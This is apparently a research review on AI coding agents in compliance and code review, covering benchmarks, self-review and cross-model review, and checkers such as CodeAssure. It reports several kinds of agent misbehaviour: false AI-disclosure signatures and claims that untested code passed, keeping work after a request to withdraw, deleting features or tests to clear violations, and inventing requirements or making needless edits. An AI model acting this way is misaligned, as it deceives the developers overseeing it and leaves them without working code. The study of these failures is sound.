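Yang and colleagues suggest that agents are trained to complete tasks and never rewarded for stopping. That is plausible, but the experiment may exaggerate the problem. The agents prepared their contributions in an isolated copy of the project and did not send them to anyone, so an agent could reasonably fix the code and let the person who asked decide whether to submit it. This objection is weaker for runs in which an agent kept its work despite an explicit request to withdraw.

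Some agents only appeared to comply. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes disclosed the use of AI but signed as Claude, a different company's model. A checker that looked only for a disclosure would have accepted these false signatures. In other runs, agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been involved, or claimed that all tests had passed when they had not run them. GPT-5.3-Codex also submitted nothing in 19 runs on projects that banned AI work. A simple count would have recorded these runs as compliance, but the agent had failed to solve the problem or given up, and it never mentioned the ban.

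Most cells in the table are based on 25 to 30 runs per agent, but the cells for leaving a step to a person are based on only nine or ten. Even zero in 30 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 11.6%. Another model judged most of the runs. The researchers calibrated it against their own labels and found no errors in a random sample of its decisions.

### From articles of law to code

Data-protection law presents the same difficulty as SOC 2, because someone has to decide which lines of code break which article. *GDPR-Bench-Android* contains 1,951 violations that annotators identified in 15 open-source Android projects. It tests 11 methods, including eight language models from 2024 and 2025.

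The models did best on short pieces of code. When Qwen2.5-72B was given the lines in question, in 61.6% of cases its first answer was an article that the annotators had listed. For whole files, the best method, an agent that could search the code, gave a correct first answer only 17.4% of the time.

Listing every article that a piece of code violates was much harder. The benchmark measures this with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

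F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

It calculates F1 for each article and averages the results, so an article with one example counts as much as an article with hundreds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average, 5.75%.

These low scores are partly due to the test itself. Every example is a violation, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a method raises a false alarm on compliant code. More than half the examples come from a single program for secretly controlling other people's phones. The labels are also debatable. For example, the annotators marked a line that opens the phone's camera as unlawful because it does not verify a legal basis for collecting the data, but nobody can tell from that line alone whether the program asks for consent somewhere else. One method averaged only 4.2% even though it could look up the benchmark's own labelled examples while answering.

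*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the interpretation explicit by turning the law into a program. GPT-5 translates each provision into two conditions, one for when it applies and one for when someone complies with it. A case violates the provision if the first is true and the second is false. GPT-5 also writes yes-or-no questions, which a smaller model answers from a description of the case. The program then works out the verdict from the answers.

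In one Korean case, an agency gave facial images to outside companies in June 2020 but did not disclose the sharing until October 2021. A language model working without the program detected the disclosure and classified the agency as compliant. The law required that people be able to look up this information at any time, so Kim and colleagues had the system check separately whether the agency had disclosed it in June 2020, which exposed the violation.

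The system had a higher F1 than any of the five alternatives on cases under three laws. The alternatives all used the same small model to judge the cases.

| Law | Small model alone | Best alternative | Code-as-Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 46.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| GDPR | 43.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| Korean data-protection law | 29.4 | 43.0 | 55.3 |

The benefit may be smaller for stronger models. On a separate test about American telemarketing rules, GPT-5 alone was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the system.

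Code-as-Auditor judges written descriptions of cases and has not been tried on source code. Its main advantage for compliance work is that a lawyer can read the conditions and see how the system interpreted each provision. That review is still necessary because the system checks its translation for completeness and consistency but cannot guarantee that it preserves the meaning of the law. More automatic checking did not solve this problem. Performance peaked at about ten rounds of revision, and F1 on the Korean cases had fallen by 16.3 points by the fourteenth round.

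When a case description does not answer one of the system's questions, the system treats the missing fact as unproven and does not count it as a violation. That suits a legal case, where the accuser has to prove the charge, but in a software check it would let a program pass without evidence of a required control. Kim and colleagues suggest giving the unanswered questions to a person, who can look for the missing facts.

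## Whether an agent finds its own mistakes

Putting unanswered questions to a person takes time, and a coding agent always has a quicker reviewer available in the model that wrote the code. In self-review, that model checks its own code, while in cross-model review a different model checks it. Either can cover rules that no static analyzer tests, whether from a security standard or a project's own conventions, but only if the reviewer notices what the writer overlooked.

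### Why a writer and reviewer may miss the same flaws

Some of a model's mistakes come from its training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model trained on public code reproduces the security flaws in that code. A model that learned a weak way of storing passwords may use it and then miss the flaw when reviewing the code.

Other mistakes come from how the model understood the task. Two of the upload programs in Vanta's experiment let anyone download users' documents without logging in. If a model takes the request to mean a download page open to anyone, it may read the request the same way when it reviews the code and conclude that the code does what the user wanted. If the review happens in the same conversation, its context also includes the reasons it gave for writing the code that way.

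Suppose reviewers A and B miss a flaw with probabilities *m*_A and *m*_B. The chance that both miss it is

*m*_A *m*_B + *c*,

where *c* is the covariance, which measures how far their misses coincide. Two reviewers that each miss 40% of flaws will together miss 16% if their misses are independent (*c* = 0), but 40% if they always miss the same ones.

Using a different model does not make *c* zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that models trained on similar data share much the same vulnerability patterns. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. According to Song's summary in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two models on one leaderboard chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. The errors of larger, more accurate models were more strongly correlated.

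### Do models go easy on their own work?

Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) that models became less accurate when they tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models preferred their own text, and that this preference grew with their ability to recognise it. Both papers predate current coding agents, and the second is about summaries rather than code.

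Later work suggests that whether a model corrects an error depends on where the error appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave models the same errors either as part of their own output or as text from outside. Models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they corrected in the outside text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier paper by Song, reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% across the 14 open-source models in that test. For Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, it was 41.4%. Models corrected more of their own errors when made to continue with a word such as "But" or "However", so they already had the ability to do so. These tests used mathematics problems, and the 14 open-source models did no extended reasoning.

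*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found a similar effect with code. Ten models often rated the same output more favourably when it appeared as something they had just produced. The tests included judging whether code was correct and whether to approve a pull request. The bias was strongest when a model judged work it had actually just generated, and much weaker or absent for work by people or other models. A test that only shows a model stored code may therefore underestimate how lenient the model is during a real task.

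It is less clear that models favour their own code because they recognise it. *Style, Not Self* (2026) asked models to identify which of two solutions a named model had written. Their highest accuracy was 82%, on a pair of models whose solutions differed so much in length that length alone gave the right answer 89% of the time. On two other pairs, every judge did worse than chance. The one clear case of self-preference, Claude Haiku favouring its own solutions, disappeared on closer testing. If leniency comes from the conversation rather than from recognising a style, reviewing the code in a fresh session should remove much of that leniency.

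### Knowing about a flaw and writing it anyway

A model can often find flaws in its own code. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 programs that a theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to review it for security. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable (78.7%). However, the test included no safe programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

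Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, make the same claim on weaker evidence. They gave 81 Python tasks to seven tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, and found 995 vulnerabilities in the 567 resulting programs. CodeQL searched for six kinds of flaw and GPT-4o for six others, so GPT-4o was the only model that reviewed its own code. It reported 60 flaws in its own code and between 53 and 69 in the code from each of the other tools, which shows no obvious leniency. But the actual number of flaws in each set is unknown, and GPT-4o reviewed the code in separate requests, where *Self-Attribution Bias* would predict less leniency.

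Some of the tools also labelled their own code as dangerous. One program included the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" Morkonda and colleagues conclude that the models prioritize working code over secure code. Similarly, the models in Vanta's experiment added many controls only when the prompt mentioned SOC 2.

*SPLASH* (2026) proposes a way to bring out this unused knowledge. A model reads finished code twice, once with instructions to review its security and once with instructions to review its style. For each token *t*, the method calculates

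*d* = log *p*(*t* | security review) − log *p*(*t* | style review),

where *p* is the probability that the model would copy that token unchanged. A strongly negative *d* means that the model would rather have written something else, for reasons specific to security. Subtracting the style score removes general dislike of the code. The calculation points to the suspicious statement without any further training, but it can only reveal flaws that the reviewing model has some ability to recognise.

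### Two models review each other

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of review on 116 medium and hard programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solved every problem, then reviewed their own solutions and the other model's. The reviewer received the problem and the draft but not the conversation that produced the draft, and it could not run code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version, which the researchers scored with hidden tests.

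| Writer | Reviewer | Final pass rate | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

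Self-review can work, since GPT-5.5 corrected nearly two-thirds of its own failures. Cross-model review did better than self-review on GPT-5.5's drafts but significantly worse on Claude's. This pattern fits differences in the reviewers' ability better than differences in their independence. If independence mattered most, cross-model review would have done better on both models' drafts. Claude was the stronger programmer, and no combination of the two models beat Claude working alone.

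The quality of the draft matters too. Let *p* be the share of drafts that already work, *g* the share of failing drafts that the reviewer fixes, and *h* the share of working drafts that it breaks. Review raises the pass rate only if

*g*(1 − *p*) > *hp*.

GPT-5.5 wrote 83 working drafts and 33 failing ones, so to improve its code overall, a reviewer had to fix failing drafts at more than 2.5 times the rate at which it broke working ones. Claude wrote 106 working drafts and 10 failing ones, so the ratio had to exceed 10.6. GPT-5.5's ratio on its own drafts was about 8.8, so even if it had reviewed Claude's drafts equally well, it would have made them slightly worse overall.

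Xiang and colleagues read some of the changes by hand. In one, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working method for finding a running median with one that failed the tests. Useful reviews tended to repair one detail and keep the rest. In another case, Claude left the program's logic unchanged and only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test system from reading the solution.

The experiment cannot fully separate ability from independence, because it used only two models and one was much better at the task. The requirement to return a program may also have encouraged needless rewriting. A reviewer that could run tests would probably break fewer drafts. The tests measured whether programs gave correct answers, so the results may not apply to security or compliance.

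Review also adds cost and time. GPT-5.5's self-review added about $0.12 and 29 seconds per problem, while Claude's review of GPT-5.5 added $0.25 and 74 seconds. Self-review increased Claude's cost by 72% for no gain.

### A fresh session or a different model

Song tried to separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it then planted 150 errors, five in each artifact, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function. Claude and three models from other companies reviewed the artifacts 900 times under ten conditions, with 90 reviews per condition.

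The table shows the conditions that are easiest to compare. Every reviewer got the same instructions and saw the artifact without the original request, but the same-session reviewer also had the earlier conversation. F1, also used in the GDPR benchmark, combines precision and recall, so a reviewer scores well only if both are high. Song calculated F1 for each review and averaged the results.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
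|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

Reviews in a fresh session scored only slightly higher than reviews in the same session, and the difference was not significant. Song's earlier paper had reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, but it used only the first of three runs. Asking for a second review in the same conversation did worse, with an F1 of 21.7%, and was the only condition that differed significantly from the fresh session.

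However, planted errors may not be a fair test of leniency. Claude inserted them in a separate session, so the original conversation contained no arguments for them. They also could not include a misunderstanding of the task that the writer and reviewer shared.

Song also combined pairs of reviews. One fresh-session review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The difference was statistically significant, but a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64 errors, so much of the advantage may come from using a better reviewer. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews is a better test of whether mixing models helps. On the 29 artifacts where every review succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76. This difference was not significant (*p* = 0.18), so the experiment does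 not show a benefit from mixing models.

The reviewers' misses did tend to coincide. If *r*_A and *r*_B are the shares of errors that two independent reviewers find, together they should find

*r*_A + *r*_B − *r*_A *r*_B.

Claude found 56 errors in its review and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 different errors, whereas independent reviewers with the same recall would have found about 96. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the share of errors found to only 58.0%.

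Using a different model as the reviewer also produces new false positives. Song used a keyword search to attribute 9.4% of the cross-model false positives to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In these cases, the reviewer most often said that a feature or tool in the artifact did not exist.

The fresh session had the highest F1 on code alone, 40.7%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same instructions. GPT-5.4 did much better on the tutorials. There were only ten artifacts of each kind and no significance test, so these differences are weak guidance for choosing a code reviewer.

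Song's data have serious problems, most of which the paper discloses:

- The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output. Song excluded one whole run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.
- Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the 42.7% figure comes from the best pair of runs.
- A program matched the findings to the planted errors partly by comparing words with Korean descriptions, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first fresh-session run were in English. The program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.
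- GPT-5.4 ran as an agent that could read files, and Song has no record of which folder it could see.

Song repeated the comparison on another benchmark's published results, where the mixed pair gained only 0.5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

### Faulting sound code

A reviewer can wrongly reject correct code as well as accept faulty code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty solution. The models had to judge from the code alone whether a solution met the written requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a fix.

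Models rejected more correct programs when given the longer prompts. On the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, and 73.2% when it also had to explain and fix them. The share of faulty programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed less, rejecting 26.2% of correct programs with the shortest prompt and 36.0% with the longest.

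On ordinary code, where most functions work, such a reviewer would produce mostly false alarms. If 10 of 100 functions were faulty, then at GPT-4o's HumanEval rates the short prompt would flag about 33 functions, 10 of them faulty, for a precision of 29%. The long, stricter prompt would flag about 76, lowering precision to 13%. It would catch almost no additional faulty functions, because the short prompt already catches nearly all of them.

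Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would trigger it. In another 14.1%, the model invented a requirement. An agent that acted on such a review might add a restriction nobody asked for. Some rejections may be defensible, because a short task description can leave out how to handle unusual inputs. Most of the five models are also well behind current ones. Jin and Chen propose treating the reviewer's fix as evidence, by running tests on both the original program and the fixed version.

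This harshness is compatible with the leniency reported in *Self-Attribution Bias*. A model tends to approve its latest work when asked whether it is acceptable, but tends to find problems when asked to explain and fix them. Changing the prompt changes how readily the model reports problems, but does not necessarily make it better at telling sound code from faulty code.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in agents that edit code. Its benchmark, FixedBench, contains 200 real bug reports from open-source Python projects in which the researchers had already fixed the reported bug. Agents should therefore have left the program alone, although they could still edit tests and documentation. Five models made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases, even though they could run the code and the fix was the latest entry in the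 project's history.

The next table shows how often two of the agents correctly left the program alone, depending on their instructions.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

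Telling the agents to reproduce the bug helped only when they were also told that changing nothing was an acceptable result. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made no significant difference. In some recorded sessions, agents established that the bug was already fixed but edited the code anyway.

But the best instructions also made agents more likely to leave broken code alone. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared 150 projects in which an earlier agent had applied a fix that did not work. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. When the instructions allowed them to change nothing, those figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. The agents seem to have treated the presence of a fix as evidence that it worked. An agent reviewing its own failed repair faces a similar situation, although a different model had written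 the fixes in this test.

FixedBench counts any unnecessary change to the program as a failure, whether or not it breaks anything, so its figures do not measure damage.

### The case for replacing human reviewers

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that for most changes, review by agents should replace mandatory review by people. The paper reports no new experiment. Its case rests on three claims:

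- **Agents can do what reviewers do.** They can look for defects, enforce conventions, explain changes to the team and keep documentation current. They can also read the whole project and run its tests, while a person often reads only the changed lines.
- **Human review of agent code gives false assurance.** Agents write more than people can examine. The code looks plausible and its tests pass, so a busy reviewer approves it.
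- **People are too expensive.** Developers in large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for comments.

Human reviewers also miss a great deal, including most of the leaked secrets in Sakib and colleagues' study, so the argument does not depend on agents being excellent reviewers. Monperrus also cites a study at Microsoft that found reviews rarely catch deep logical errors. If an agent misses half the flaws and a hurried person misses more, requiring the person's review instead of the agent's makes the code less safe.

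Monperrus concedes that an agent may silently approve a faulty change. As the main remedy, Monperrus proposes that several independent agents, potentially based on different models, review each change and agree before it is approved. Monperrus also concedes that a model may overlook the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write, and would therefore leave security approval to leading models specialised in cybersecurity. People would step in when an agent reports uncertainty or a change carries high risk.

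Song's results suggest that a panel of different models would still miss many errors, since 42% of the planted errors were missed by all three models. Requiring unanimous approval would also increase false alarms. With Jin and Chen's shortest prompt, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each rejected about 26% of the correct HumanEval programs. If their mistakes were independent, a panel requiring all three to approve would block about 59% of correct programs. Correlated mistakes would block fewer, but then the reviewers would add less independent scrutiny.

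In Song's experiment, Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in the same artifacts in three fresh-session runs. This contradicts Monperrus, who also describes agent reviews as deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same review.

### Security review agents at Airbnb

The best test of the argument on real company code comes from Airbnb. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) collected vulnerabilities that Airbnb had fixed after outside researchers, hired testers or its own engineers reported them. For 40 of them, an agent reviewed the pull request that had introduced the flaw. For 49, it searched the project as it stood just before the fix. The agent was not told which flaw to look for, or whether there was one. GPT-5.5 then judged whether acting on the agent's findings would have substantially reduced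 the problem.

| Model | Flaws found in pull requests | Flaws found in whole projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the better reviewer in Xiang and colleagues' experiment but found the fewest flaws here. Only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus 4.7 opened no files beyond the changes it was shown and reported no flaws. A model's skill at correcting short programs is therefore weak evidence of how well it will review security in a large project.

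When the models missed a flaw in a pull request, they usually reported no security problem at all. This happened in 74% of such cases for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and in 90% for Opus 4.7. This is a serious problem for Monperrus's plan to call in a person when an agent is uncertain, because these reviews gave no one a reason to look. The agents reported nothing partly because their instructions told them to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm.

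Some flaws were found only when a different model checked the code. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both examined code that let callers bypass an access check. Sonnet called it an unconventional way to write the program, while GPT-5.5 recognised that anyone could trigger a privileged operation without logging in. But GPT-5.5 read a file containing a well-known dangerous function three times and reported nothing, though Sonnet reliably caught that flaw.

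All three models consistently missed four other kinds of flaw: errors in business rules and resource limits, third-party components with known vulnerabilities, private data fields exposed in responses, and attacks that pass through several services. To catch the exposed fields, the agents would have needed to know which data Airbnb classifies as internal, and the code did not contain that information. Another model with access to the same code would lack it too. This matters for privacy compliance because whether a disclosure is allowed often depends on facts outside the program.

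The study had no human reviewers for comparison, so it does not show that people would do better. Every flaw in the set had already reached Airbnb's production code, so the company's checks at the time had failed to stop it. An agent that finds half of these flaws would be a valuable addition to those checks. But the set leaves out every flaw that reviewers caught before release, and those flaws matter most when a company considers removing the reviewers. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also ran each test only once, did not measure false alarms, and had GPT-5.5 judge some of its own findings.

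### What human reviewers know

Some evidence on that missing comparison comes from the Japanese company GA technologies. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns human review comments into rules for an agent. Before writing a rule, the system hides the human comment from a model and has it review the same change up to three times. In 627 of 974 cases (64%), the model never raised the point the person had made.

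This figure overstates the gap for review comments in general because the system first selected mostly comments with lasting value for the company. Another model classified pairs of comments as matching or not. The tests used several model versions in everyday work rather than a controlled experiment. Some of the human comments may also have been matters of preference.

Once someone had written the knowledge down, agents could often use it. A model detected all ten constructed changes that broke a rule when it had the rule, and eight when it had only the original human discussion. This supports Monperrus's view that agents can take over routine enforcement. But the rules came from people reviewing code, so a company that ended human review would need another way to discover new ones.

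Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of design, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. Much compliance work falls within these exceptions, and some safety standards separately require the checker to be independent of the writer. For that work, the proposal changes less than its title suggests, because people would still have to approve the code and would need enough time to examine it properly.

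## Removing the feature to clear the violation

An agent may never discover a rule that its project has not written down, so one remedy is a separate checker that tests code against such rules and reports violations to the agent. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested this remedy with a checker called CodeAssure. Wynter is affiliated with CodeAssure Labs, which develops and sells the checker. The checker's findings helped every model in the experiment, but agents could also clear a violation by deleting the new feature that contained it instead of repairing the code.

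### The planted violations

Wynter's test set has 30 pull requests, each adding a small feature to a copy of one of ten open-source projects. Twenty-five contain a total of 31 planted defects, and the other five are correct. In three pull requests, the defect is visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function that other code still calls by its old name. Most of the other defective ones break a project-specific rule. One such rule prohibits code in the storage layer from starting its own threads, another prohibits data modules from importing the code for web pages, and a third requires every new command to come with a test.

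Three models worked on the pull requests through Claude Code: Claude Haiku 4.5 (small), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) and Claude Fable 5.1 (large). Each model attempted each pull request five times alone and five times with CodeAssure's findings, for a total of 125 runs per model in each workflow on the defective pull requests. When working alone, the agent had to review the changes against the project's conventions and structure and fix any problems they introduced. When given CodeAssure's findings, it had to fix those, and it got a second attempt if any remained after the first. Each finding included the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no corrected code. The agent could not compile code or run tests in either workflow.

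### Counting a deletion as a success

A scoring program, which Wynter's team wrote separately from the checker, sorted the runs into three outcomes:

- **Repaired.** Every planted defect is gone, and every non-test file that the pull request added still exists and contains code.
- **Feature removed.** Every planted defect is gone, but the agent deleted or emptied at least one of those files. In two pull requests whose feature was a new name for something, undoing the renaming also counts.
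- **Not repaired.** At least one planted defect remains, whatever else the agent did.

If success only means that the defect is gone, removing the feature counts the same as repairing it. When Fable worked alone, it repaired the defect in 56 of 125 runs, removed the feature in 44 and left a defect in 25. Its success rate by that measure is 80%, although it made repairs in only 45% of runs. Sonnet's success rate is lower, at 72%, but it made repairs about as often as Fable, in 47% of runs. A company that compared models only by cleared violations could choose the one that removes features most often.

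Fable removed the feature most often when a pull request broke an architecture rule, doing so in 24 of 45 such runs. The planted defect was usually in a file that the pull request had added. Deleting that file is specification gaming, because it literally does "fix any problems" the pull request introduced, but the developer wanted a working feature that followed the rule.

The count of 44 may be slightly too high. If an agent moved the new code into an existing file and then deleted the empty original, the scorer could wrongly count the feature as removed.

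Automatic repair tools were removing functionality to pass tests long before language models wrote code. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined GenProg, a system that altered faulty programs until they passed a set of tests. Its developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs, but Qi and colleagues found correct fixes for only two. Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. Some removed critical safety checks. Qi and colleagues then built a tool that could only remove functionality, and it correctly fixed three of the bugs, one more than GenProg.

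Current agents still remove features when they repair security flaws. *PatchBench* (2026), a set of 213 vulnerability-patching tasks, reports that one common way agents' patches fail is by deleting the offending operation or the entire function it served. The attack then stops working because the code it targeted no longer runs. Deletion is sometimes the right repair, though, such as removing the second release when a program releases the same memory twice.

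When agents fix bugs, by contrast, they tend to delete too little, according to *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), which compared their fixes with those of human developers. In 29% of the fixes that passed the tests, the agent kept code that the developer had removed and added a condition to bypass it. For 34 tasks in which the developer had deleted a lot of code, the researchers added a check that the obsolete code was gone, and the success rate of four recent models fell from 63.2% to 41.9%.

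The two results may be compatible. Old code is usually risky to remove because other code depends on it and tests fail without it. In Wynter's pull requests, the offending file was new, and little or nothing depended on it. In both cases, the measure of success did not cover the part the agent got wrong.

### What the findings and the deletion check added

CodeAssure guards against deletion by reporting it to the agent as another finding when a file that the pull request added disappears. To measure how much this contributes, Wynter reran the checker's workflow with only the deletion check turned off.

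The scorer checks code without building it, so Wynter also applied a stricter test of success. After the runs, the team built the repaired versions and reviewed each change for missing features. The last column of the table counts only repairs that compiled and kept the feature.

| Model | Workflow | Defect gone | Runs with feature removed | Repaired, compiles and keeps feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
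| Haiku 4.5 | Alone | 38% | 13 | 26% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Findings, deletion check off | 86% | 19 | 54% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Findings, deletion check on | 91% | 7 | 69% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Alone | 72% | 31 | 46% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Findings, deletion check off | 97% | 29 | 70% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Findings, deletion check on | 96% | 2 | 90% |
| Fable 5.1 | Alone | 80% | 44 | 45% |
| Fable 5.1 | Findings, deletion check off | 100% | 17 | 85% |
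| Fable 5.1 | Findings, deletion check on | 100% | 0 | 93% |

With the full checker, Haiku's share of working repairs rose from 26% to 69%, Sonnet's from 46% to 90% and Fable's from 45% to 93%. All three gains are statistically significant even though Wynter treats the 25 pull requests, rather than the 125 runs, as the sample. The size of the gains is less certain. Sonnet's, for example, has a 95% interval of 26 to 64 percentage points.

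The findings helped mostly with rules that the agents could not infer from the code. When the defect was visible in the code, the three models repaired it in 44 of 45 runs without findings. When the pull request broke an architecture rule, the scorer counted repairs in 37 of 135 runs without findings and 121 of 135 with them. The models could usually make the repair once the findings identified the rule and where the code broke it.

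Sonnet, when given the checker's findings, cost $0.17 per change and produced twice as many working repairs as Fable did without them at $0.91. These costs include the use of the checker but not licences or other expenses. Somebody also has to write down each project's rules before a checker can apply them.

Turning off the deletion check raised the number of removals from 7 to 19 for Haiku, from 2 to 29 for Sonnet and from 0 to 17 for Fable. The share of runs that eliminated the defect hardly changed, so a developer who watched only that figure would see no reason for the check. Working repairs fell by 15, 21 and 8 percentage points, respectively. The drop for Fable is not statistically significant, partly because nine of the rewrites it made with the check on, all in one project, did not compile.

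Sonnet's removals barely changed when it received findings without the deletion check, at 29 compared with 31 when working alone. Fable's removals fell from 44 to 17 before the deletion check was applied. Knowing the exact violation may have made a repair easier than starting again, but Fable also had different instructions and a second attempt in these runs.

The agent still removed a feature in nine runs with the check on. In six, CodeAssure reported the missing feature but the agent did not restore it. In two, CodeAssure did not detect the removal, and Wynter has not established why. In the last, Haiku emptied the file instead of deleting it, and the check does not cover emptied files.

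Restricting the agent's permissions might be a simpler defence. In an earlier study by Wynter, agents needed a person's approval to delete a file, which they could not get when running unattended. Under this rule, agents with the same checker repaired 91% to 100% of runs. But that study used different changes and an earlier Sonnet model, and Wynter did not compare the two approaches on the same pull requests.

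### Deletions inside a surviving file

An agent can also clear a violation by removing a feature and leaving the rest of the file in place. Neither a ban on deleting files nor CodeAssure's check would stop this. Wynter's team read the changes and found 21 Python repairs of this kind. They come from two pull requests that add a validator (a function that rejects invalid data) to the code that defines the data's structure. The validator imports code from the service layer, which the project's rules forbid. A proper repair would move the validation to a part of the program that is allowed to use that code. In these runs the agent deleted the validator, and no other code performed its check.

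The file still exists, the program compiles, and the code follows the layering rule. The checker and the scorer both accepted the result. Eight of the 21 repairs came from runs with the deletion check on. In compliance work, removing a validator to satisfy a rule about code organisation could do more harm than the original violation, because the validator may itself be a control, such as one that keeps malformed personal data out of a database.

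Wynter suggests extending the deletion check from files to functions and validators. That would catch a deleted function but not one that still exists and no longer works. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a crash in OpenSC, a program that converts a name to a number and uses the number as a position in an array without checking that the array is long enough. The developer's patch adds the missing check. A faulty patch reverses a condition, so the program rejects every valid name before reaching the array. The faulty patch builds, passes the project's tests and stops the crash, but it makes the feature useless. Sarker and Lahiri created it by altering the developer's patch, so it does not show how often agents make this mistake.

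They propose checking that every input that did not crash the original program produces the same behavior in the patched version. This comparison caught 64% of 251 faulty patches, while running the same inputs and looking only for new crashes or failed builds caught 6%. It also flagged 18% of 134 correct patches, in some cases because the developers had changed the program's behavior on purpose. If only one patch in ten were faulty, about 28% of the flagged patches would be faulty at those rates, so a person would still have to review many harmless differences. All the patches were for memory errors, and the method has not been tested on rule violations like Wynter's. Meta (2025) also looks beyond the original crash when it verifies AI-written patches in its AutoPatchBench benchmark, by trying many generated inputs and comparing program behavior.

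Tests are a weaker safeguard when the agent writes or maintains them. In *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), agents had to remove obsolete code that the researchers had put back into 34 Python projects. Kimi K3 deleted a method that one program still needed, then wrote a test confirming that the method was absent. This test passed even though the project's own test failed. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that could not get one test to pass after several attempts and silently removed it. The final report then showed a 100% pass rate.

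### One broken call out of four

One of Wynter's pull requests adds a required parameter to a shared function. Four existing calls do not supply it, so they are broken. CodeAssure reported only one of them.

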